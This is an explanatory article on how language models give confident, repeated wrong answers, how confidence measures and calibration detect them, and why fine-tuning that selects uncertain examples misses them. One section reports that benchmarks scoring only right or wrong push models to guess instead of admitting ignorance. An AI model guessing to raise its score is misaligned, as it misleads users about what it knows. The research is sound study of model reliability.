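# Confident systematic errors in language models, and whether fine-tuning on uncertain outputs corrects them

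## What is a confident systematic error?

A confident systematic error is a wrong answer that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives repeatedly and with high confidence to the same question. Most automatic methods for catching a model's mistakes use signs of doubt, such as a low probability or an answer that changes when the question is asked again. Confident systematic errors show no such signs. Some methods of fine-tuning, the further training developers use to adjust an existing model, also use signs of doubt to select training material, so they might miss these errors too.

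### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of words that often run to three or four characters. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 1 and all other tokens have negligible probabilities, the two probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. It either draws the token at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling pick the most probable token more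 often, and temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training uses a vast body of text and adjusts the weights to make each next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues with a much smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a question with an answer to imitate, and each token of the answer has a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 4.6 for one with probability 0.01, so the examples to which the model gave low probability change its weights most. Other kinds of fine-tuning raise the probability of answers that people prefer or that a checking program accepts.

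Any of these can change how concentrated the probabilities are and which answer is most probable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one family of models through successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the spread of probabilities, and preference training then widened the gap between the most probable token and the alternatives, including for wrong answers.

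A label is a judgement of whether an answer is correct. In most experiments, a program or a second language model makes this judgement by comparing the answer with a reference answer from a dataset. Some labels are wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the reference exactly, and when they checked forty supposed errors by hand, one was correct. An external label is one that does not come from the model being trained. Researchers can also make labels from the model's own output, for instance by treating its most frequent answer as correct, but this marks a repeated error as correct.

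### Three measures of confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the common measures of confidence into three groups, according to whether they read probabilities, compare repeated answers or ask the model. Suppose someone asks a model which river runs through Velmark, an invented town on the invented river Orla. Ten sampled answers come back:

| Answer | Times given |
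|---|---|
| "The Tesna." | 4 |
| "It is the Tesna." | 3 |
| "The Tesna runs through Velmark." | 2 |
| "The Orla." | 1 |

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If the four tokens of "The Tesna." have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.9, the product is about 0.40. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the fourth root of the product, about 0.80. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but conceded that it has little theoretical justification.

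Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the same answer. Nine of the ten samples name the Tesna, so self-consistency is 0.9. Measuring it requires a rule for which answers count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if a language model judged that each implies the other.

The model can also state its confidence when asked, for example by writing "60%". That figure is generated text and need not match the model's token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two ratings of the same question-and-answer pairs correlated at only 0.63. Real models tend to overstate their confidence. On hard ten-option exam questions in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

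So the same wrong answer has a confidence of 0.40, 0.80, 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the measure. With a cut-off at 0.85, it counts as a confident error only if confidence is measured by agreement, which gives 0.9. A claim that a model is confident therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and about 2.30 when ten outcomes are equally likely. For the four wordings in the table, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.28, a fairly high value that mostly reflects uncertainty about phrasing. Semantic entropy, used by Farquhar and colleagues, groups answers by meaning before applying the formula. The shares are then 0.9 for the Tesna and 0.1 for the Orla, and the entropy falls to 0.33.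 (This version only counts answers; the full version adds up their sequence probabilities within each group.) Token entropy applies the formula to the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and some fine-tuning methods use it to decide which parts of a text to train on.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. If a model gives a hundred answers at a confidence of 0.9 and sixty are right, the gap is 0.30. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If the model also gives a hundred answers at 0.5 and fifty are right, the gap in that bin is zero and the expected calibration error is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model still makes confident errors, since five in a hundred of its answers at a confidence of 0.95 should be wrong.

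AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two errors have confidences of 0.92 and 0.40. The error at 0.40 has lower confidence than all three correct answers, and the error at 0.92 has lower confidence than only one. The error therefore has the lower confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Halving every confidence would worsen the calibration but not change the AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same.

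An average of this kind can therefore be good even when a whole group of errors is among the answers that look safest. Across thirty combinations of task and model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings, so it does find many errors. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

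### Right or wrong, confident or unsure

Sorting outputs by a confidence cut-off and a binary label gives four cases. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at a geometric-mean probability of 0.95 and gave each case a letter.

| Case | Letter | What happens if one trusts only confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | Gate A | A good answer goes through |
| Confident and wrong | Gate B | An error goes through |
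| Unsure and wrong | Gate C | The filter stops an error |
| Unsure and right | Gate D | The filter stops a good answer |

By its confidence score, an answer in Gate B looks like one in Gate A. The label makes the difference.

None of this determines whether an error is systematic. A systematic error recurs when the model is sampled again, whereas a random error depends on which answer happens to be sampled. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a random error, in which a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a strict test for systematic errors. It took the greedy answer and fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent only if all sixteen answers meant the same thing.

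Confidence and repetition usually go together, but not always. Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each Gate B error of the fine-tuned models. The identical false name recurred for 68.4% of those errors and varied for the rest. Repetition can also occur without confidence. Under greedy decoding, a model gives its leading answer every time, even if that answer has a probability of only 0.3, so repetition is evidence of confidence only when the answers are sampled. A model can also name a different river on each attempt while stating 95% confidence in every one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* traces the strongest failures of stated confidence to similar cases, where accuracy was low and token probabilities were scattered.

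The terminology in this literature can be confusing. Many papers call all these errors "hallucinations", and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with that word in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. "Confabulation" is even more confusing. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an arbitrary error that changes with the random draw, while Kim and colleagues use it for nearly the opposite, an error that no rewording fixes, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

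### Hard cases

The Velmark answer has a stable meaning but a low sequence probability. Farquhar and colleagues report a real example in which a model consistently placed refineries and mills in the industrial sector of construction but worded the answer differently each time. Entropy over wordings flagged the answer as unreliable, while semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, did not. The answer was correct, but both measures would treat an equally stable wrong answer the same way. Grouping by meaning can also fail. In another case, the method counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so semantic entropy indicated uncertainty when there was hardly any.

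Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer and its label fixed and changed only the preceding prompt. The mean probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The prompt did more than rescale the probabilities, because the ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. A low token probability is therefore weak grounds for classifying a repeated error as uncertain, but a training method that uses only token probability will classify it that way.

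Errors that disappear when someone rewords the question are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues asked each question in up to thirty paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. Of the questions that two mid-sized models got wrong, 62% fell into this group and 36% stayed wrong in every variant. These shares depend on which paraphrases are tried. Trying more of them can only move errors from the second group to the first, so the 36% is an upper limit, though the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

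An error that disappears when the question is reworded can still be systematic, because users who choose the original wording will keep getting the wrong answer. A model can also get every paraphrase of a question wrong but give different wrong answers, so the persistent group in this study contains some errors that are random in Farquhar's sense. The study also defines confidence loosely, counting any answer without an explicit hedge as confident. When an added instruction allowed the model to say that it did not know, the persistent share fell from 36% to 4%, with expressions of uncertainty accounting for most of the difference.

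A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it gets right elsewhere. Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known if a model produced it in all six attempts, then asked again with a differently worded introduction. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Depending on the model, the dataset and the measure, between 9% and 43% of such errors were above the threshold for high certainty, which the researchers had set at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

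These lapses recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), compared the confident lapses that two different prompts produced. For Llama on trivia questions, 27% of the combined set appeared under both prompts, against about 4% for random selections of errors of the same size. Lapses that recur qualify as confident systematic errors, but their cause differs from that of errors where the model never produces the right answer, which the earlier study deliberately excluded. The remedy may differ too. In *HACK*, shifting a model's internal activations towards the pattern typical of true answers corrected 13 to 21% of the lapses, but only 5 to 7% of errors on facts that the models had never produced.

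### Unknown unknowns

Before chatbots, researchers working on image classifiers called confident errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, give the example of a classifier trained only on zebras, birds and trains that labelled an aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. They credit Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) with the argument that classes missing from the training data lead to systematic mistakes, and their remedy was to have people supply the missing labels. Such a classifier always gives the same image the same label, so "systematic" there refers to errors across a whole region of inputs, such as all aeroplanes. With a language model, one has to check question by question whether an error repeats.

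Han and colleagues explain the name by saying that the classifier is not aware of its mistake, and people similarly say that a language model treats its error as correct. The phrase should mean only that the usual measures of confidence do not mark the answer as doubtful. Tan and colleagues tested these measures on errors where every sample agreed. Semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. This is almost true by definition, because the entropy is zero when all samples agree, and no correct answer can score lower. Sequence probability did little better, at 0.46 to 0.63.

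Yet the model did contain some signs of doubt. When it was asked whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "True" scored between 0.53 and 0.75. Probes scored higher, at 0.69 to 0.86. A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It must be trained on answers that are already labeled.

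## How often are language models confidently wrong, and why?

Base models, which have only been pre-trained, rarely make confident errors on short factual questions, while chat models make many more. The evidence comes mainly from Huang and colleagues, who compared five base models with their fine-tuned chat versions, at sizes from 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered 22,267 questions: 12,509 from PopQA (which covers many obscure people and works) and 9,758 from TriviaQA (written by quiz enthusiasts). To grade each greedy answer, a program searched it for the reference answer or a known alias. "Confident" again means a geometric-mean probability of at least 0.95.

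| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Increase | Share of confident answers that are wrong, base | Same share, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

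The last two columns show the share of confident answers that are wrong. A well-calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with confidence above 0.95, and all five base models stay within that limit. The chat versions have error rates two to five times the limit. They also give 1.7 to 3.6 times as many confident right answers as the base models, so fine-tuning raised confidence in general, and confident errors increased with it.

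Confident errors make up only 5 to 17% of the chat models' errors, and the rest fall below the confidence cut-off. In principle, a method that targets low-confidence answers can therefore reach most errors, although an answer at 0.94 also falls below the cut-off and would hardly look doubtful.

Most of the confident errors are also systematic. The 68.4% recurrence rate given earlier is for Mistral-7B at a temperature of 0.7, and Qwen3-8B's was 72.3%. Mistral's rate was 94.2% at a temperature of 0.2 and 44.1% at 1.0. Raising the temperature mostly replaced one wrong answer with others. Only about 7% of Mistral's samples were correct at 0.7, and about 12% at 1.0.

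Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in chat models, which is close to chance. This result appears alongside the resampling of confident errors, and it is unclear whether the 0.51 covers all the chat models' answers or only the confident ones. If it covers only the confident ones, part of the fall comes from the selection, because samples rarely disagree on questions chosen for high confidence.

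Setting a stricter cut-off helps a little. Among the 5,537 answers that Mistral-7B gave with a probability of at least 0.95, 74.6% were right. Discarding the least confident fifth raised that to 77.7%, but removed about 690 right answers along with about 420 wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, the same step raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. Token probability therefore still carries some information above 0.95, but most of the errors remain after the stricter cut-off.

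### How reliable are the counts?

String matching can mark right answers as wrong, but it seems to have rarely done so here. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed that 493 were false, including the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

The exact numbers are less certain because they differ between parts of the paper. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B goes from 50 confident errors to 1,768, a 35-fold rise, but in a separate test of prompt formats it goes from 92 to 924, a 10-fold rise. For Mistral-7B, the rise is 14-fold in the main comparison and 26-fold in the format test. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B makes 38, 23 or 63 confident errors, depending on the table. Fine-tuning lowers Mistral-7B's overall accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main comparison, but in a breakdown by dataset its accuracy rises on both PopQA and TriviaQA. The direction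 of the effect on confident errors is still credible, because they rise at least tenfold in all the comparisons of official chat models in their normal format.

The prompt format explains part of the rise. Chat models normally receive each question inside a template, fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Huang and colleagues tested three chat models with and without the template.

| Model | Base | Chat, with template | Chat, without template |
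|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the changed weights, not the template, cause most of the increase. The counts support this only weakly. For Llama-3-8B, removing the template eliminated 529 of the 619 additional errors. The chat model still made 108 errors without the template, six times the base model's 18, so the weights matter too. According to the paper's appendix, the base models' prompts also included two worked examples before each question, while the prompts for the chat models without a template included none. This difference may matter, because Kim and Kang found that the preceding text can greatly change the probability of the same answer.

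All of these results come from small open models giving short answers. They provide little evidence about how often the largest commercial systems are confidently wrong, especially when those systems reason at length or search the web before answering.

### Errors on facts the model can produce

*HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, tested whether a model could have answered correctly under another prompt, which Huang and colleagues did not test. It used three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, each time after three worked examples. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on about 66% of questions and wrong all six times on about 30%. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the shares were about 32% and 63%. Few questions fell in between, so six right answers are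 a reasonable test of whether a model can reliably produce a fact.

In the second round of questions, some introductions instructed the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one told a story, with deliberate typing errors, about two students who only needed to pass a test. Depending on the model, dataset and introduction, the models now gave wrong answers for 3% to 14% of the facts they had reliably answered before. Mistral-7B had placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but put it in the Pacific when told to keep its replies "grounded in facts and precision". The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the wording of the introduction may not explain the whole effect.

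Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in these lapses in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. They fitted each cut-off on equal numbers of lapses and right answers, which made it stricter than the natural mix would have. The share of lapses that were confident ranged from 9% to 43% overall and varied widely between datasets. By first-token probability, base Mistral-7B was confident in 17.6% of its lapses on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions.

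Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how common confident lapses are. With the more natural introductions, Mistral-7B erred on 4.9% of the TriviaQA facts it otherwise answered reliably, so confident lapses affected a little under 1% of those facts. The same calculation gives 3% to 4% on Natural Questions.

These rates are not directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' counts, because "confident" means something much weaker here. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, by Simhi and colleagues, used the same kind of fitted cut-off, which for base Mistral-7B under one prompt was a first-token probability of only 0.5. About 20% of the lapses were above it. In the chat version of the same model, about 20% of lapses had a probability of 0.9 or more. That agrees with the rise in confidence that Huang and colleagues found after fine-tuning, using a different set of errors. Confidence in lapses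 was about as high in the 27-billion-weight Gemma-2 as in the 9-billion-weight version, or slightly higher.

### Stated confidence in the middle of a calculation

Token probability and agreement separate many errors from right answers, but a model's stated confidence can fail to do even that. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four open chat models to solve mathematics problems step by step and, after each step, to give a percentage confidence in that step and another in the solution so far. From 15,200 attempts, he kept problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger language model, then located the first mistake in each solution, given the reference solution but not the percentages. It found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from a human-labelled benchmark, and agreed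 with a manual check on 28 of 30 of the experiment's own solutions.

This yielded 2,017 solutions with an error. At the first wrong step, average stated confidence in the step was between 95.3% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence in the solution so far fell by ten points or more at under 9% of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B and under 2% in the other models. When Theron compared right and wrong steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561. Assuming only that later steps are more likely to be wrong gave a higher AUROC, 0.69 to 0.74, because a solution that has gone wrong usually stays wrong.

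These errors come with high stated confidence, but many are probably not systematic. The same model solved the same problem in other attempts, so comparing its final answers across attempts would often have revealed uncertainty. A training method that relied on stated confidence would miss errors that a method based on agreement between answers could find.

Theron also tested whether the models could use doubt that came from outside. He cut solutions off after the wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue eight times. He did the same with correct partial solutions, to measure the harm from a false alarm.

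| Model | Errors corrected after "95%" | Errors corrected after "10%" | Correct solutions kept after "95%" | Correct solutions kept after "10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low percentage rating made every model correct more errors, even though it contained no information about what was wrong. When the prompt also instructed the models to re-examine their work at any rating below 50%, the correction rate rose to as much as 38.5%. So the models could correct some of these errors but did not detect them while writing.

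Whether adding doubt helps overall depends on how often the alarm is right. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 10% tag gains 10.2 percentage points on wrong steps and loses 13.0 on correct ones. If a fraction π of alarms is right, the expected gain is 10.2π − 13.0(1 − π), which is positive only when π exceeds 0.56. The break-even point is 0.36 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.67 for Mistral-7B. Adding doubt indiscriminately can therefore do more harm than good, so an external check is needed to identify which steps to doubt.

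### Gaps and falsehoods in the training data

Why do models produce false answers in the first place? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pre-training would lead to errors even if every text in the training data were true. Their argument compares writing a statement with judging one. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible falsehoods. A language model can serve as the judge if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. They prove that

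error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, usually tiny compared with |E|. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training data gives them. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down. If both terms are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of statements must produce errors at least 20% of the time.

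Arbitrary facts are the hardest to judge because they follow no pattern. A person's name does not reveal their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date cannot work it out. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many others never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

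But this argument explains errors in general, and it suggests that models should be unsure when they get arbitrary facts wrong. A well-calibrated model with no information about a birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365, so its answers should vary. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts. Huang and colleagues' base models fit the same pattern, since nearly all their errors fell below the cut-off.

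False training data can make even a base model confidently wrong. Suppose nine out of ten texts about Velmark, the invented town from the previous section, name the wrong river. The model minimizes its average penalty by giving the wrong river a probability of 0.9. It is then well calibrated to the texts but not to the facts, and it will repeat the error in about nine samples out of ten. Kalai and colleagues list this cause under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but don't analyse it formally. They also note that post-training (all training after pre-training) reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

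Other errors arise because a model is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The remedy here was a different way of working out the answer, whereas more examples of birthdays would help with errors about birthdays.

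### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from saying "I don't know" when they lack the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as either right or wrong and give no points for admitting ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will therefore favour guessing.

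One proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then loses one point on average, so it is better to say "I don't know", which scores zero.

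This explains the lack of "I don't know" answers more directly than it explains high token probabilities, because a guess with a low probability still receives full marks when it is right. But the argument can be extended to high probabilities. Suppose three answers have a 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 chance of being right. A model that samples them in those proportions scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 on average, while a model that always gives the first scores 0.40. Training for a higher score therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, even though it is wrong 60% of the time.

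### How post-training sharpens the probabilities

This concentration of probability on the leading answer is called sharpening, and several kinds of training seem to cause it. Huang and colleagues compared models stage by stage, and the clearest counts come from Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Stage | Confident errors | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|
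| Base model | 63 | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 2.82 |
| After preference training | 621 | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning with a checking program | 852 | 1.94 |

Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length cannot explain the trend. In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning because the model had started to answer in full sentences. This drop can mislead, because ordinary variation in wording lowered the average token probability even as the entropy of the first token fell.

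Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of how preference training can produce confident errors. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Let Δ be how much training has raised the better answer's log-probability relative to the worse one's. The penalty for a pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where β is a fixed positive number and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Its slope with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ, so increasing Δ always lowers the penalty and training never reaches a point where it should stop. They argue that if the model lacks the relevant fact, Δ can still grow without the model gaining any knowledge.

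The slope never reaches zero, but it shrinks quickly, and at βΔ = 4 it is less than 4% of its starting size. An ordinary amount of training may therefore have only a small effect, as one of the paper's experiments suggests. A Mistral-7B chat model started with 1,615 confident errors and had 1,630 after one pass through the preference data and 2,409 after eight. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8% between the first pass and the eighth. Capping the gap prevented most of the rise in confident errors. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth under ordinary DPO, so the mechanism does not affect all models equally.

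The sharpening becomes visible late in the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert any layer's output into provisional token scores. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores up to about layer 26. Within three more layers the gap exceeded 4 points, and a 4-point gap makes the first token about 55 times as probable as the second. Confident correct answers followed the same pattern, so the timing does not distinguish them from false ones.

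### How the causes combine

Huang and colleagues call post-training a primary driver of confident errors, whereas Kalai and colleagues trace errors to pre-training. These claims are mostly compatible, because the first is about confidence and the second is about false answers. The chat version of Mistral-7B made 22% more errors than the base version in Huang and colleagues' main comparison, but 18% fewer in their breakdown by dataset. Confident errors rose 14-fold in the main comparison and 26-fold in the breakdown. Fine-tuning mainly added confidence to a model that already gave many wrong answers.

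The explanations do compete when applied to individual errors. If false training data were the main cause of errors about obscure facts, the base models should already have been confidently wrong on these questions, but they seldom were. This is weaker evidence about popular myths, which many texts repeat and which a set like PopQA hardly tests. Neither false data nor a gap in the data easily explains the lapses in *HACK*, where the same model answered correctly under another prompt.

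The rank of the right answer's first token among all possible tokens helps distinguish facts a model hasn't learned from facts it has learned but fails to recall. Huang and colleagues measured this rank for confident errors of the chat models. On TriviaQA, the median rank was 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen3-8B, so the right answer was often among the leading candidates. On PopQA, the median ranks were 42 and 16, which suggests that the models had learned much less about those facts. Even when the right token ranked between second and fifth, its score was usually far below the leading token's, with a difference of 3 to 10 points in 69% of these cases.

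## Why does selecting uncertain examples miss confident errors?

Methods that select training examples by uncertainty label the answers that look doubtful. A confident error does not look doubtful, so it gets no label and training has nothing to correct it with. This argument is sound for a single round of selection, and simple arithmetic gives the number of errors left. The argument is weaker if training on some questions changes the answers to others, or if the model's confidence in an error falls later.

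### How uncertainty sampling works

The idea comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people will label. Uncertainty sampling is its simplest and most common strategy. Mussmann and Liang, in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, trace it to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale on text classifiers. The usual procedure has five steps:

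1. People label a small random sample, called the seed set, and a first model trains on it.
2. The model scores every unlabelled example in the pool by its confidence.
3. People label the example, or the batch, with the lowest confidence.
4. The model trains again with the new labels included.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

For a classifier with two classes, a low-confidence example lies close to the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other. For a language model, the score has to cover a whole answer. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) uses the loss on the tokens of the answer that the model itself generated. An answer with a high probability has a low loss, so this method selects it last, even if it is wrong.

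### The errors that remain

A confidence gate is the rule that decides which examples may affect training. Let c(x) be the model's confidence in its answer to question x, and let τ be a threshold. The gate gives each question a weight:

w(x) = 1 if c(x) < τ, and w(x) = 0 if c(x) ≥ τ

Labelling the least confident answers first amounts to the same rule, except that the size of the budget determines τ.

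Suppose that training corrects every error below the threshold, spoils no right answer, and leaves all answers above the threshold unchanged. The remaining errors are then exactly the answers that were both wrong and above the threshold. Real training will correct fewer errors than this, so the result is a floor:

remaining error rate ≥ P(wrong and c ≥ τ)

The floor holds only if there is no spillover, meaning that training on some questions does not change the model's answers to questions it wasn't trained on.

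Huang and colleagues' counts for the chat version of Mistral-7B show how large the floor can be. The four cells total 22,229 answers, 38 fewer than the 22,267 questions in the test.

| | Below 0.95 | 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11,605 | 1,366 |
| Right | 5,125 | 4,133 |
| Share wrong | 69.4% | 24.8% |

Correcting every wrong answer below the confidence threshold would remove 89% of the errors and raise accuracy from 42% to 94%. The remaining errors, 6.1% of all answers, would all be confident ones. Someone who trusted only the 5,499 answers that were above the threshold before the correction would see no benefit, because a quarter of those would still be wrong.

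The floor is 0.2% to 0.5% for the five base models and 2.5% to 9.3% for their chat versions, so a confidence gate misses very little in a model that has only been pre-trained. Raising the threshold lowers the floor but requires more labels.

### What a limited budget changes

Correcting everything below 0.95 would take 16,730 labels, three quarters of the whole set. Few developers would pay for that many, and with a smaller budget the floor is not the main limit. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 labels for the Mistral-7B answers and spreads them at random within one of three groups:

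| Group | Errors found | Confident errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Answers below 0.95 | 694 | 0 |
| All answers | 584 | 61 |
| Answers at 0.95 or above | 248 | 248 |

Labels below the 0.95 confidence threshold expose the most errors, since finding each error takes about 1.4 labels there and about 4 above it. Labeling the least confident examples first would probably expose still more. Even if training corrected all 694 errors, more than 12,000 would remain, and only about one in nine of those would be confident. A developer who simply wants fewer errors should therefore start below the threshold and move above it only when the errors below it run out.

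This changes if confident errors do more harm than uncertain ones, as they may when a filter already sends doubtful answers to a person. If the filter catches every doubtful answer, only the errors above the threshold reach users. Labelling confident answers first is the better use of the budget if a confident error is at least 2.8 times as harmful as an uncertain one (694 divided by 248).

### What a correct label would do

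The penalty −ln p for each token of a training answer is called the cross-entropy loss. Training works from its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each number in the model changes. For the score z(i) of token i, the gradient has a simple form. Writing out the softmax for the correct token y gives

loss = −z(y) + ln Σ e^z(j)

and differentiating with respect to z(i) gives

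gradient = p(i) − t(i)

Here the target t(i) is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so the correct token's score rises and the others fall.

In the earlier example of the invented town of Velmark, the model gives the river as the Tesna, but the right answer is the Orla. For brevity, the example treats each name as one token.

| Token | Probability, confident error | Gradient | Probability, unsure error | Gradient |
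|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesna (wrong) | 0.98 | +0.98 | 0.55 | +0.55 |
| Orla (right) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| All others | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

The label produces a larger gradient for the confident error than for the uncertain example, and a larger loss (4.6 against 1.4). With a threshold of 0.95, the gate excludes the confident error, even though training on it would have changed the scores more.

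Because of the larger gradient, a correct label does more per step on the confident error, but it also has a larger gap to close. The wrong token starts 4.6 points ahead of the right one, compared with 0.8 points for the unsure error. At the initial rates of change, closing the larger gap takes nearly four times as many steps, so a single pass over the example may leave the wrong token ahead.

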